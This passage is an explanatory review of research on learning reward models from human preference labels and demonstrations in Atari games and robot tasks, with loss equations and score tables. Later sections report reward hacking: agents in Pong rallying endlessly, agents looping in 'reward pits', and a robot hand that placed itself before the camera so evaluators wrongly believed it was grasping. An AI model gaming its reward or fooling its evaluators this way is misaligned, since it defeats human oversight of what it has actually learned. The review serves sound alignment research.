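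In the main phase, the reward model trains on one labelled pair for every step the agent takes, ten times the 2017 rate. Training three reward models would have tripled this work, which is one reason Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble. They kept the precautions from 2017 and also added random noise to the pictures and penalised large predicted rewards to keep the single model from memorising its labels.

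### How DQfD learns from recordings

The agent's learning algorithm was DQfD. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, developed it for problems such as controlling a data centre, where there are records of an earlier controller but no accurate simulator to practise in. Like DQN, it learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. Training reduces a sum of three losses:

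J = J_Q + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

The λs are fixed weights, and J_L2 is the usual penalty on large network weights. J_Q makes the estimates consistent with each other. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, so for a single step the loss is

J_Q = (r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. A second version of this loss looks several steps ahead (three in the 2018 experiments), so that the value of a reward reaches earlier moves sooner.

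J_E makes the agent imitate, and it applies only to the recordings:

J_E = max [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the expert took, the maximum is over all actions, and l(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other. The loss is zero only if the estimate for the expert's action is at least 1 higher than the estimate for every other action. If the estimate is 2 for the expert's action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The margin of 1 is large compared with the learned rewards, which had a standard deviation of 0.05.

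The agent needs both losses. The recordings contain only actions that the expert chose, so nothing in them corrects an estimate that is far too high for some other action, and J_Q would spread that estimate to earlier moves. J_E keeps such estimates down. Hester and colleagues explain that with J_E alone, the agent could copy the expert, but its estimates would not be consistent from one step to the next, and reinforcement learning could not build on them.

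DQfD also reuses old experience, training on samples from a replay buffer that keeps the latest million steps. This is harmless when the reward is the game score, because a brick in *Breakout* is worth the same whenever the agent hit it. A learned reward, though, changes after every round, and a million steps cover ten rounds. The recordings stay in the buffer permanently, so any rewards stored with them would soon be hundreds of rounds out of date. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored no rewards and used the current reward model to calculate them each time the agent trained on a batch.

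### The games and the recordings

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues left out *Space Invaders* because they had no recordings of it, and added three games in which points are hard to find by chance: *Montezuma's Revenge*; *Private Eye*, in which a detective searches for clues; and *Hero*, in which the player blasts through mine walls to rescue people. All three are hard even for agents trained on the score. When Hester and colleagues trained a strong version of DQN on the true reward without demonstrations, it averaged 0.1 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 154 in *Private Eye*.

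Both teams used the same recordings, made by an expert game tester. The last column of the table gives the score Hester and colleagues' agent reached by imitation alone. The playing times assume fifteen steps a second.

| Game | Minutes recorded | Expert's average | Expert's best | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 43 | 16,204 | 19,844 | 366 |
| *Breakout* | 12 | 38 | 79 | 3.5 |
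| *Enduro* | 47 | 641 | 803 | 135 |
| *Hero* | 37 | 71,023 | 99,320 | 5,903 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 20 | 33,220 | 34,900 | 576 |
| *Pong* | 20 | −8 | 0 | −20.4 |
| *Private Eye* | 12 | 72,415 | 74,456 | 43,048 |
| *Q\*bert* | 84 | 89,210 | 99,450 | 5,134 |
| *Seaquest* | 64 | 74,374 | 101,120 | 196 |

Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: imitation alone, labels alone, demonstrations with labels, and demonstrations with both labels and autolabels. They ran each of the last three with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. The first batch was 500 labels in the full schedule and proportionally smaller in the others. At 750 labels an hour, the full schedule takes about nine hours and the shortest an hour and a half. The synthetic oracle gave the labels in these runs, and each result is an average of three runs. Contractors gave the labels in a few further runs that used demonstrations.

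### Where demonstrations decided the result

Demonstrations made a large difference in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Q\*bert*. With labels alone, the agents made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, and extra labels did not help in *Hero*. In *Q\*bert*, agents with demonstrations and the shortest label schedule did better than agents with six times as many labels and no demonstrations.

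Extra labels also helped most in these four games once the agent had demonstrations. Annotators can only judge what the agent does, and an agent that has learned to reach new rooms gives them more behavior to judge.

A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, improved scores significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. With 3,400 labels, demonstrations and autolabels, even the worst game did better than the median game with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. However, this comparison uses a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best result from any of their own set-ups, so a game in which every set-up did badly can still score high.

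Labels did not help in *Private Eye*, where demonstrations with labels did much worse than imitation alone. Most pairs of clips in this game are ties because neither clip contains any points, and a reward model that trains mainly on ties learns little about what to reward. Adding autolabels solved the problem, and the agents reached a score of 52,000. Autolabels are never ties, and they may have helped by giving the agent some reward for looking like the expert during the long stretches without points. They also helped in *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

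In *Breakout*, autolabels made the results worse. A good player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and breaks many bricks, but the expert never did this. An autolabel depends only on where a clip came from, so the program would rank a clip of the expert missing the ball above a clip of the agent breaking a brick. This rule is safe when the expert is much better than the early agent and stays better, but in *Breakout* the agents became better than the expert.

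Demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro*, and possibly in *Seaquest*. The *Enduro* agents easily outscored the expert, but J_E kept pushing them to drive like the expert. The learned reward didn't cause this, since demonstrations also lowered scores when Hester and colleagues trained on the true reward. The average fell from 2,200 to 1,930 in *Enduro*, and from 16.7 to 10.7 in *Pong*, where the expert was also weak.

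### Learned reward against true reward

Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those DQfD had reached on the true reward to see how much the learned reward lowered performance. The next table adds approximate scores for their agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | Learned reward, no demonstrations | Learned reward, demonstrations and autolabels | True reward, demonstrations |
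|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | no figure given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

With demonstrations, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in *Pong* and *Private Eye*. They reached between 62 and 79 percent of the true-reward score in *BeamRider*, *Enduro*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*, and about a third or less in *Hero* and *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, where they never learned to surface, they reached 4 percent.

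Ibarz and colleagues warn that this does not compare like with like, because labels covered less than 1 percent of their agents' experience. There are other differences between the two sets of experiments. The true-reward scores are averages over the best stretch of 3 million steps in each run, whereas the learned-reward scores are from the end of training. The true reward also told the agent how large each reward was. Hester and colleagues did not clip rewards but replaced each one with its logarithm:

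r_agent = sign(r) · log(1 + |r|)

A reward of 25,000 in *Private Eye* then becomes 10.1 and a reward of 10 becomes 2.4, so the agent still receives a much larger reward for the first. Comparisons are a poor way to convey how much better one outcome is than another. All three differences favour the true reward, so the two wins for the learned reward are more surprising.

The true reward was also a weak baseline in *Private Eye*. DQfD averaged 42,457, slightly less than the 43,048 it reached by imitation alone, so reinforcement learning on the true reward added nothing. Autolabels encourage an agent to stay closer to the expert, which may lead to a higher score. This explanation is a guess, since no run combined autolabels with the true reward.

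### DQN in place of A2C

The 2018 runs without demonstrations repeat the 2017 experiment with a different learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues compare the scores from the two experiments. They call the 2017 algorithm A3C, a close relative of A2C.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
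| *Breakout* | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| *Enduro* | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" concludes that reward learning works with two very different algorithms and "comparable success". That is fair on average, but in four of the six games one algorithm scored at least twice as much as the other with its longer schedule. In *Enduro*, the 2017 agents scored zero with the oracle's labels and the DQN agents scored 1,600, which fits the earlier explanation that A2C explores badly in this game. So a low score in 2017 was not necessarily caused by the labels or the reward model.

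In the table, DQN did worse in *BeamRider* and *Q\*bert* when it had twice as many labels, but this is probably noise, since there were only three runs each. The 2017 agents scored 20 points in *Breakout*, lower than the 50 that Christiano and colleagues reported for agents with enough labels. The 2018 method also dropped the ensemble and trained its reward model more heavily, so the learning algorithm may not account for every difference.

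### Seven wins and two superhuman games

According to the abstract, Ibarz and colleagues' method beats imitation in seven games and is "strictly superhuman" in two. In the body of the paper, they report that demonstrations with labels beat imitation in every game except *Private Eye*, which makes eight, and that this held in every condition in six games. They write in the discussion that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation in seven games, so the abstract's figure seems to be the count for the shortest schedule. Eight is the count with enough labels, and six probably leaves out games where at least one variant of the set-up lost.

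Imitation was a weak baseline in several of these games. Hester and colleagues' imitating agent scored −20.4 in *Pong*, where a random player scores about −20.7, and its 196 points in *Seaquest* were less than 0.3 percent of the expert's average. An agent could beat it in those games without playing well. The wins in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert* are more impressive because the imitating agent had learned something useful there.

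The agents were superhuman in two games, *Pong* and *Enduro*, judged against a single human game tester. The tester lost at *Pong* by eight points on average and never finished ahead. The agents scored 19 out of a maximum of 21, which also beats the 14.6 that the usual benchmark tables give for a better human player. In *Enduro*, the agents scored 1,200, well above the tester's best score of 803.

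*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) lists three games in which the 2018 agents beat the best demonstration. The third is *Breakout*, where the agent scored 85 points and the best demonstration scored 79. Ibarz and colleagues don't say why they left *Breakout* out of their own count, but its scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling.

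### Failed ideas and reviewers' objections

Because poor demonstrations held agents back, Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually reducing the influence of J_E during training. Scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the agent needs the expert's guidance throughout training. A fixed schedule can't suit both kinds of game, so either someone would have to know in advance whether the expert is good, or the agent would have to find out during training.

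The researchers also asked for labels on pairs in which both clips came from the recorded demonstrations, hoping to teach the reward model about more of the game, but this made no difference. Giving the reward model the agent's actions as well as the screen made no difference either. Because the policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the screen, sharing part of the network between them might have reduced the number of labels needed, but it made training unstable. Starting from a network already trained to recognise photographs helped slightly in a few games.

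An anonymous conference reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper anticipated the *Enduro* problem, asking what happens when the demonstrations are bad and the agent can never discard them. Another worried that the oracle might just be helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward, and argued that the method should be compared with DQfD using the true reward. The published appendix includes that comparison, with the mixed results described above.

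The same reviewer proposed a test of whether people should spend their time on extra demonstrations or on labels. Ibarz and colleagues did not run it, but their partial results suggest that labels were the better use of time in the four games that depended most on demonstrations. Extra labels kept helping in those games, while half of the recordings worked about as well as all of them, so further games by the same expert would probably have added little. Recordings by a better expert might have added more in *Enduro* and *Breakout*.

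### Learning from ranked bad games

DQfD trains an agent to copy every recording. Brown and colleagues instead ranked twelve recordings, most of them of bad play, from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward model to the ranking and then trains an agent on that reward, without any imitation or further labels. The reward model is meant to learn what improves from the worst recording to the best, so that an agent can improve beyond the best one.

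The reward model has nearly the same design as in the 2017 and 2018 experiments, and uses the same formula for turning sums of rewards into choices. T-REX takes a short stretch from each of two games and labels the one from the higher-ranked game as better. These labels are often wrong, because part of a bad game can be better than part of a good one. To reduce these errors, T-REX never starts the stretch from the better game earlier than the one from the worse game. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a later part of a bad one, and encourages a reward that rises as the player gets further.

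Partly trained agents played the games, which were ranked by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with the 2018 agents that had demonstrations and autolabels.

| Game | Best game given to T-REX | T-REX agent | Best game given to 2018 agent | 2018 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| *Breakout* | 32 | 221 | 79 | 85 |
| *Enduro* | 84 | 587 | 803 | 1,200 |
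| *Hero* | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| *Pong* | −6 | −2 | 0 | 19 |
| *Q\*bert* | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 600 | 747 | 101,120 | 500 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in every game it shared with the 2018 study except *Hero*, and also in *Space Invaders*. It beat the 2018 agents in three games, although their demonstrations were on average 38 times better than its own. Ranking twelve demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues compare this with 3,400 labels for the 2018 agents, but the scores they quote for those agents come from the full schedule of 6,800 labels.

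The comparison favors T-REX in other ways. Its scores come from the best of three runs, while the 2018 scores are averages of three. Whole games also take longer to compare than 1.7-second clips. Most importantly, the demonstrations came from agents trained on the real score, and training such agents requires already having a reward.

The high score in *Q\*bert* is not good evidence that the learned reward was accurate. Brown and colleagues found that its predictions did not follow the true score well. The agent had found a way to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the demonstrations showed. In *Pong*, the reward model came to assign higher rewards to long games with no clear winner.

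Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with rankings from Mechanical Turk workers, who compared the recorded games in pairs. The workers' majority choices matched the true ranking 59 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the game, and agents trained on them still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by score, T-REX beat the best novice in *Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball*, but scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best novice scored 2,600. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that such failures can occur in long games because different sections are hard to compare with each other. Ranked poor demonstrations therefore did not replace good ones in the games where the 2018 agents had needed them most.

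### Rankings without an annotator

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to rank the games. Its method, D-REX, trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator, then has it play with more and more random moves. It ranks the games from least to most random, on the assumption that more randomness means worse play. The 2018 autolabels used a similar idea with only two levels, expert and early agent. D-REX uses many levels, so its reward model is also trained on examples of play getting gradually worse.

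Brown, Goo and Niekum also derived a condition under which an agent is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's. On the right, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any step, and ε_Φ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from optimal. The proof assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. At γ = 0.99, the factor 2 / (1 − γ) is 200, so an error of 0.01 per step requires a gap of more than 2 points of discounted return. A weak demonstrator leaves much more room for such errors than a strong one. This fits the 2018 results, in which the agents surpassed the expert only in games where the expert was weak.

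A second result is that, in the ideal case, seven comparisons would eliminate 99 percent of the possible reward functions, because each would rule out half of those remaining. Real comparisons overlap and contain mistakes, and Brown, Goo and Niekum say that obtaining ideal ones is infeasible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also uses comparisons to narrow down the rewards that imperfect demonstrations leave possible.

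T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function without indicating how certain it is. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) sampled many reward functions that fit the same ranking. They froze all but the last layer of the reward model, which let them draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. The samples give a range for an agent's predicted return, and the low end shows how badly the agent might be doing if the reward model is wrong. Brown and colleagues propose using this to detect reward hacking, which Ibarz and colleagues encountered when they stopped updating the reward model.

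*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) used even less demonstration data, giving its agents a tenth of the play from a single life, and added exploration bonuses to an imitation reward. The agents beat the demonstrator in all six Atari games tested, scoring 5.33 times as much on average, though one very large ratio can dominate an average of six.

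## Where human annotators taught something other than the score

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues got most of their labels from the oracle, but they also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The contractors labelled clips for agents that had demonstrations but no autolabels. In each game, one agent trained on 6,800 human labels and another on 3,400, and each was run once.

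In the longer schedule, the contractors had to spread nine hours of labelling over about ten days because the agent played for roughly six hours between sessions. Each session required fewer labels as training went on, so the first session after the initial batch would have needed about 565 and the last fewer than 60.

Human labels led to higher scores than the oracle's in one game, *BeamRider*. Ibarz and colleagues say this is probably because the contractors rewarded useful intermediate steps. In most games the two kinds of label gave similar scores, but human labels did clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The *Montezuma's Revenge* result is the most surprising, since a person can see that the explorer is heading the right way long before it scores.

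### Plotting learned reward against the score

For their plots of predicted against true reward, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating each trained agent and its reward model. Each point stands for a stretch of play, either 25 steps long, like a clip, or 1,000 steps long, about 67 seconds. The straight line that a perfect reward model would produce is

predicted reward = a × true reward + b

Here a can be any positive number and b can be any number, because comparisons only weakly constrain the scale of a reward and do not constrain its zero point.

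In *Enduro*, the learned reward was close to a linear function of the score with both kinds of label, especially over 1,000 steps. In *Q\*bert*, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps that the model trained on the oracle's labels had learned, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, both models followed the score well. *Hero* showed a similar pattern.

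Plotting reward over a longer stretch is an easier test because random errors partly cancel, so an imprecise model can look accurate. If the errors are independent, the total error over 1,000 steps is only about six times the error over 25, while the total reward is about forty times as large.

The blur did little harm in *Q\*bert*, where human labels did not clearly fail in 2018. The plot supports the 2017 suspicion that short clips of the game are confusing, but it also suggests that an agent can learn from labels on those clips if it has demonstrations and a different learning algorithm.

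In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward model trained on human labels did not follow the game score, unlike the one trained on the oracle's labels. The plotted comparison gives the oracle's model an advantage because that model also used autolabels, but when Ibarz and colleagues compared agents trained without autolabels, those trained with the oracle's labels still scored higher. The human-trained reward models also failed to follow the score in *Breakout* and *Pong*.

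### Punished deaths and a passive explorer

Dying in *Montezuma's Revenge* costs no points. The contractors marked down clips in which the explorer died, and the agent became passive.

Suppose the reward model has learned to give 1 for a key, −1 for a death and 0 for standing still, and that the agent dies in four out of five attempts to reach the key. An attempt is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, so the agent does better by standing still. But then it gets no practice that might improve its chances. A failed attempt doesn't lower the game's score, so under that score the agent should keep trying.

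Short clips probably made the imbalance worse. Most pairs of clips in this game contain no points, so the oracle labels them ties, but a contractor who dislikes deaths has a clear preference whenever one explorer dies and the other doesn't. Deaths could easily have decided more of the human labels than treasure did. The oracle also had a penalty, but it applied only at the end of a game, after the explorer had lost several lives.

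The 2018 contractors may have penalized dying only because the researchers told them to. Christiano and colleagues had given their own contractors the general advice that a clip showing the agent's death was "definitely bad". Their guide has no entry for *Montezuma's Revenge*, which was not one of their games, and Ibarz and colleagues say only that they, too, told contractors to judge what was visible in the clip, so it is unclear whether the 2018 contractors read the same advice about death.

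Even so, it is unlikely that anyone wanted an explorer who stands still. A contractor can reasonably prefer a clip of the explorer standing still to a clip of the explorer dying without wanting the explorer to stand there for the rest of the game.

### Hits that counted for more than points

In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. Ibarz and colleagues report that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted. Each time it did this, it lost a point in *Pong* or a life in *Breakout*.

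Because the researchers had hidden the ends of games, running out of lives in *Breakout* led to a restart and another easy hit. Only the penalty for letting the ball fall discouraged this, and it evidently wasn't always large enough. A contractor can consistently prefer a hit to a miss without showing how many hits would make up for a miss.

The 2017 instructions for *Breakout* put hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks. For *Pong*, contractors were told to look for balls that got past the opponent, so a preference for mere hits would have come from the contractors themselves. The length of the clips may also have contributed, because a good return and the point it wins can easily fall in different clips, and someone who sees only the return will naturally reward it.

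Knox and colleagues would expect people to judge this way, by the quality of the decisions in a clip as well as its outcome. In the 2023 follow-up, they tested how much loops matter when a program treats such judgments as a reward. They trained agents to maximise the learned values over time and compared them with agents that always took the action with the highest learned value at that moment. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the episode.

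If hits earn a bonus, an agent can get stuck in a loop of hitting the ball, dropping it and hitting it again after the restart. Such a bonus isn't always harmful, though, since Rahtz's agent learned *Pong* from a reward that seemed to include a small one.

### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues analysed the labels and found that the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The contractors were presumably trying to help, but their preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

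Even sensible labels can produce a reward that keeps the agent going in circles. For example, a key might lie somewhere beyond the right-hand end of a corridor, and the annotator might prefer walking right to standing still, and standing still to walking left. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step fit those preferences, and walking three steps right and three steps back earns a total of 0. But rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 rank the clips in the same order, and the same lap then earns 1.5, so the agent can keep collecting reward by pacing up and down the corridor forever.

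A contractor who saw a whole lap could mark it as no better than standing still. But if a lap takes longer than 1.7 seconds, no clip shows all of it. The reward model can't detect the repetition either, because its input is only the last four frames.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form, leaving out discounting, is

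extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before a step, s′ the one after it, and Φ any function that assigns a number to each situation. If Φ is the distance walked along the corridor, every step back costs exactly what the step forward earned, and any loop adds up to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. Any other form may do so, unless the designer knows more about the task. A programmer can follow this rule when writing a formula, but a contractor choosing between two clips can't control whether the resulting rewards cancel.

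Ibarz and colleagues say the problem isn't new, and they cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) as having already argued that people are bad at shaping reward. That paper does report that treating human feedback as a reward often produces "positive reward cycles". But MacGlashan and colleagues regard the feedback as useful and blame the algorithms that misinterpret it.

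In one experiment, people on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for some people, passably for others and well for the rest. In the third, it behaved passably for everyone. Its first step in that round was always the same, but on a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen it behave badly gave the step an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well. People were therefore judging whether the dog had improved.

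Praise for improvement should stop once the learner has improved. A reward model trained on early praise may keep rewarding the same behaviour. The 2018 method kept every label, while the 2017 method kept only the latest 3,000, which might have helped by removing outdated praise. No experiment tested this. Comparisons may suffer less from the problem than ratings do, because the annotator judges each clip against another.

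In the 2017 cases where human shaping helped, the agent had less opportunity to collect human reward without making progress. The contractors preferred an ant that stood upright, and an ant can't gain by falling over and getting up again if standing the whole time ranks higher. In *Enduro*, they rewarded progress towards passing a car. Closing in on a car usually ends in overtaking it, which also raises the score, and dropping back to repeat the approach risks being passed, which contractors were told to mark down. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must make many difficult moves between a step in the right direction and the next points, so it can collect human reward for that step for a long time without reaching anything better.

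An intermediate reward therefore seems useful only if the agent can get from there to the real goal fairly soon and cannot earn the reward again by going back. This interpretation rests on a handful of single runs. Kaufmann and colleagues also call implicit shaping both a difficulty and an opportunity, though their example of success is the 2017 work itself. By 2018, people had less to add in *Enduro* because DQN learned the game well from the oracle's labels.

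### Mistakes or different goals

Some of the contractors' labels were wrong, and their error rate of 5 to 10 percent means 340 to 680 mistakes in a full schedule. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents using demonstrations and the oracle's labels, and made the oracle give wrong answers at different rates. Mistakes at the contractors' rate generally had a minor effect, but they did significant damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

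The reward model allows for random answers making about 5 percent of all labels wrong, and the contractors' error rate was one to two times that.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is probably more sensitive to labeling errors because so few of its labels are informative. If one pair in twenty includes a clip with points, and mistakes can also turn ties into preferences, a 5 percent error rate would produce about as many false preferences as there are pairs with points. In *Pong*, points are frequent, so correct labels easily outnumber the false preferences.

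Random labelling mistakes explain part of the poor result in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not much of the results in *Breakout* and *Pong*. The remaining possible explanations are the contractors' preference for hits, mistakes that weren't random, the long gaps between labelling sessions, and bad luck in a single run.

The effect of adding labels suggests that the different goal isn't the whole explanation in *Pong*. With the oracle, agents mastered the game after very few labels, whereas with contractors the score improved significantly as the number of labels grew. Extra labels can average out mistakes, and they should make an agent better at whatever its annotators want. If the contractors had wanted something quite different from points, more labels might not have raised the score. The evidence is weak, because an agent that hits the ball more often will also tend to win more points.

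The score seems a fair measure in these three games, because the contractors were supposed to teach ordinary play, and nearly anyone who knows the games would be disappointed by an explorer who stands still or a player who misses the ball on purpose. The instructions may have contributed to the penalty on deaths and the emphasis on hits in *Breakout*. But the method also turned reasonable judgments about short clips into rewards for behaviour nobody had asked for.

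Comparing longer stretches of play could reduce the problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that judging by outcomes and judging by decisions lead to the same preference if both stretches start from the same situation, run to the end of the episode and involve no luck. A contractor comparing two complete games of *Pong* could reward good returns without ranking the loser above the winner, but each label would take minutes instead of five seconds.

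## What agents did when human feedback stopped

In the standard version of both experiments, annotators labelled clips throughout training. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with labels collected only at the start, to test whether the later labels were necessary. In *Pong*, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

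### Labels on a random agent only

These Atari agents had nearly as many labels as usual (5,000 instead of 5,500), but the labels covered different play. Normally, 500 labels cover play by an agent with random weights, and the rest cover its play as it improves. In this test, every label came from the start of training.

A random player scores about −20.7 in *Pong*, where a game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so it loses about 70 points for every point it wins. The reward model therefore trained on many clips of lost points and very few of won points. If it learned to give −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, an agent could get the highest possible total, 0, by returning every ball, and winning points would add nothing.

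Christiano and colleagues' explanation for the rallies is roughly that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues add that the reward model has to estimate rewards in situations on which it has had no feedback, that its estimates can be too high, and that the *Pong* agent had found rallying *better* than winning or losing a point. A missing reward for winning would only make the agent indifferent between rallying and winning. For the agent to prefer rallying, the reward model must rate a rally above a won point. This could easily happen, because nearly every ball that left the screen in the early clips meant a lost point, and the network may have learned that any ball leaving the screen is bad. This is a guess, but it would produce the behaviour in the video.

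The rallying agent gets a game score of 0 if it never loses a point. That is far above random play and above the −8 that the game tester averaged in the 2018 demonstrations, so someone reading a table of results might take it for a mediocre player that needed more training.

Collecting all the labels at the start was a proportionally smaller change on the robot tasks, where a quarter of them normally come from the initial phase. But a robot with random weights mostly falls over or twitches, and clips of this contain little information about what separates a slow gait from a fast one. Christiano and colleagues report poor results from early-only labelling and conclude that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. Their curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but they describe the agents' behaviour only for *Pong*.

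### Why training leads to the errors

A reward model does more harm when it rates a worthless behaviour too high than when it rates a good one too low. The agent misses an opportunity when it avoids an underrated behaviour, but training pushes it towards an overrated one.

For example, suppose an agent can choose among 100 behaviours, all worth 0, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the agent will choose the behaviour with the highest prediction, and the highest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5. With 10,000 behaviours, it is about 3.9. A more thorough search finds larger errors, so a better learning algorithm can make the problem worse.

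Labels collected during training counter this because the clips come from the agent's own play. Once the agent settles on an overrated behaviour, that behaviour appears in more of the clips, and the annotator can mark it down. In the example, the agent would then move to the next most overrated behaviour, at about 2.1. Ibarz and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs chosen to fool it. Here the agent finds those inputs as a by-product of maximising its reward.

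This has a weakness, because a comparison can lower the reward for a behaviour only if the other clip shows something better. Both teams drew the two clips of a pair from the agent's recent play. If the agent only rallies, both clips show rallies and the label is a tie, which only trains the reward model to score the two rallies equally. Labels are therefore most useful while the agent is still switching between the loophole and ordinary play.

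Online labels also do little to correct the reward model when it rates behaviour too low, because the agent avoids that behaviour and the annotator sees no clips of it. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behavior*, Reddy and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent both kinds of error by asking people about imagined behaviour before any agent had tried it. As McKinney and colleagues point out, this requires a model of the environment that can generate the behaviour, and Reddy and colleagues asked for numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

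### A robot hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post about the 2017 work describes a different failure. A robot being trained to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

In *Pong*, the reward model was wrong about the task the labels were meant to teach. With the robot hand, it correctly learned which clips the evaluators preferred, but the evaluators mistakenly thought the robot was grasping the object. More labelling doesn't help in such a case, because each new label in favour of a false grasp reinforces the reward for it.

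OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. The post gives no figures for how often the false grasp appeared or how well the robot grasped afterwards.

The agent didn't need a concept of an evaluator to learn this behaviour. Hovering in front of a camera is presumably easier than closing a hand around a ball, and if the two look the same on video, they earn the same reward, so training will tend to find the easier one.

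Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction, between errors in the human feedback and a reward model that generalises poorly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead divides the problem into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, which a better reward model would in principle fix. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, which the paper takes to include the human feedback. The robot hand is hard to place in this scheme. The agent left the reward model alone, but its position in front of the camera corrupted the labels, and a reward model that fitted those labels better would only have reproduced the evaluators' mistake more closely.

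A synthetic oracle could not have revealed this failure, because it determines whether the hand is holding the object from the simulator's position data, not from the video. Most of the evidence about online feedback comes from oracle runs, so it covers errors in the reward model but not cases where the annotator is fooled.

### Freezing the reward model

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested agents that received no new human feedback during training. For each of the nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 labels, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and compared the scores after 50 million steps.

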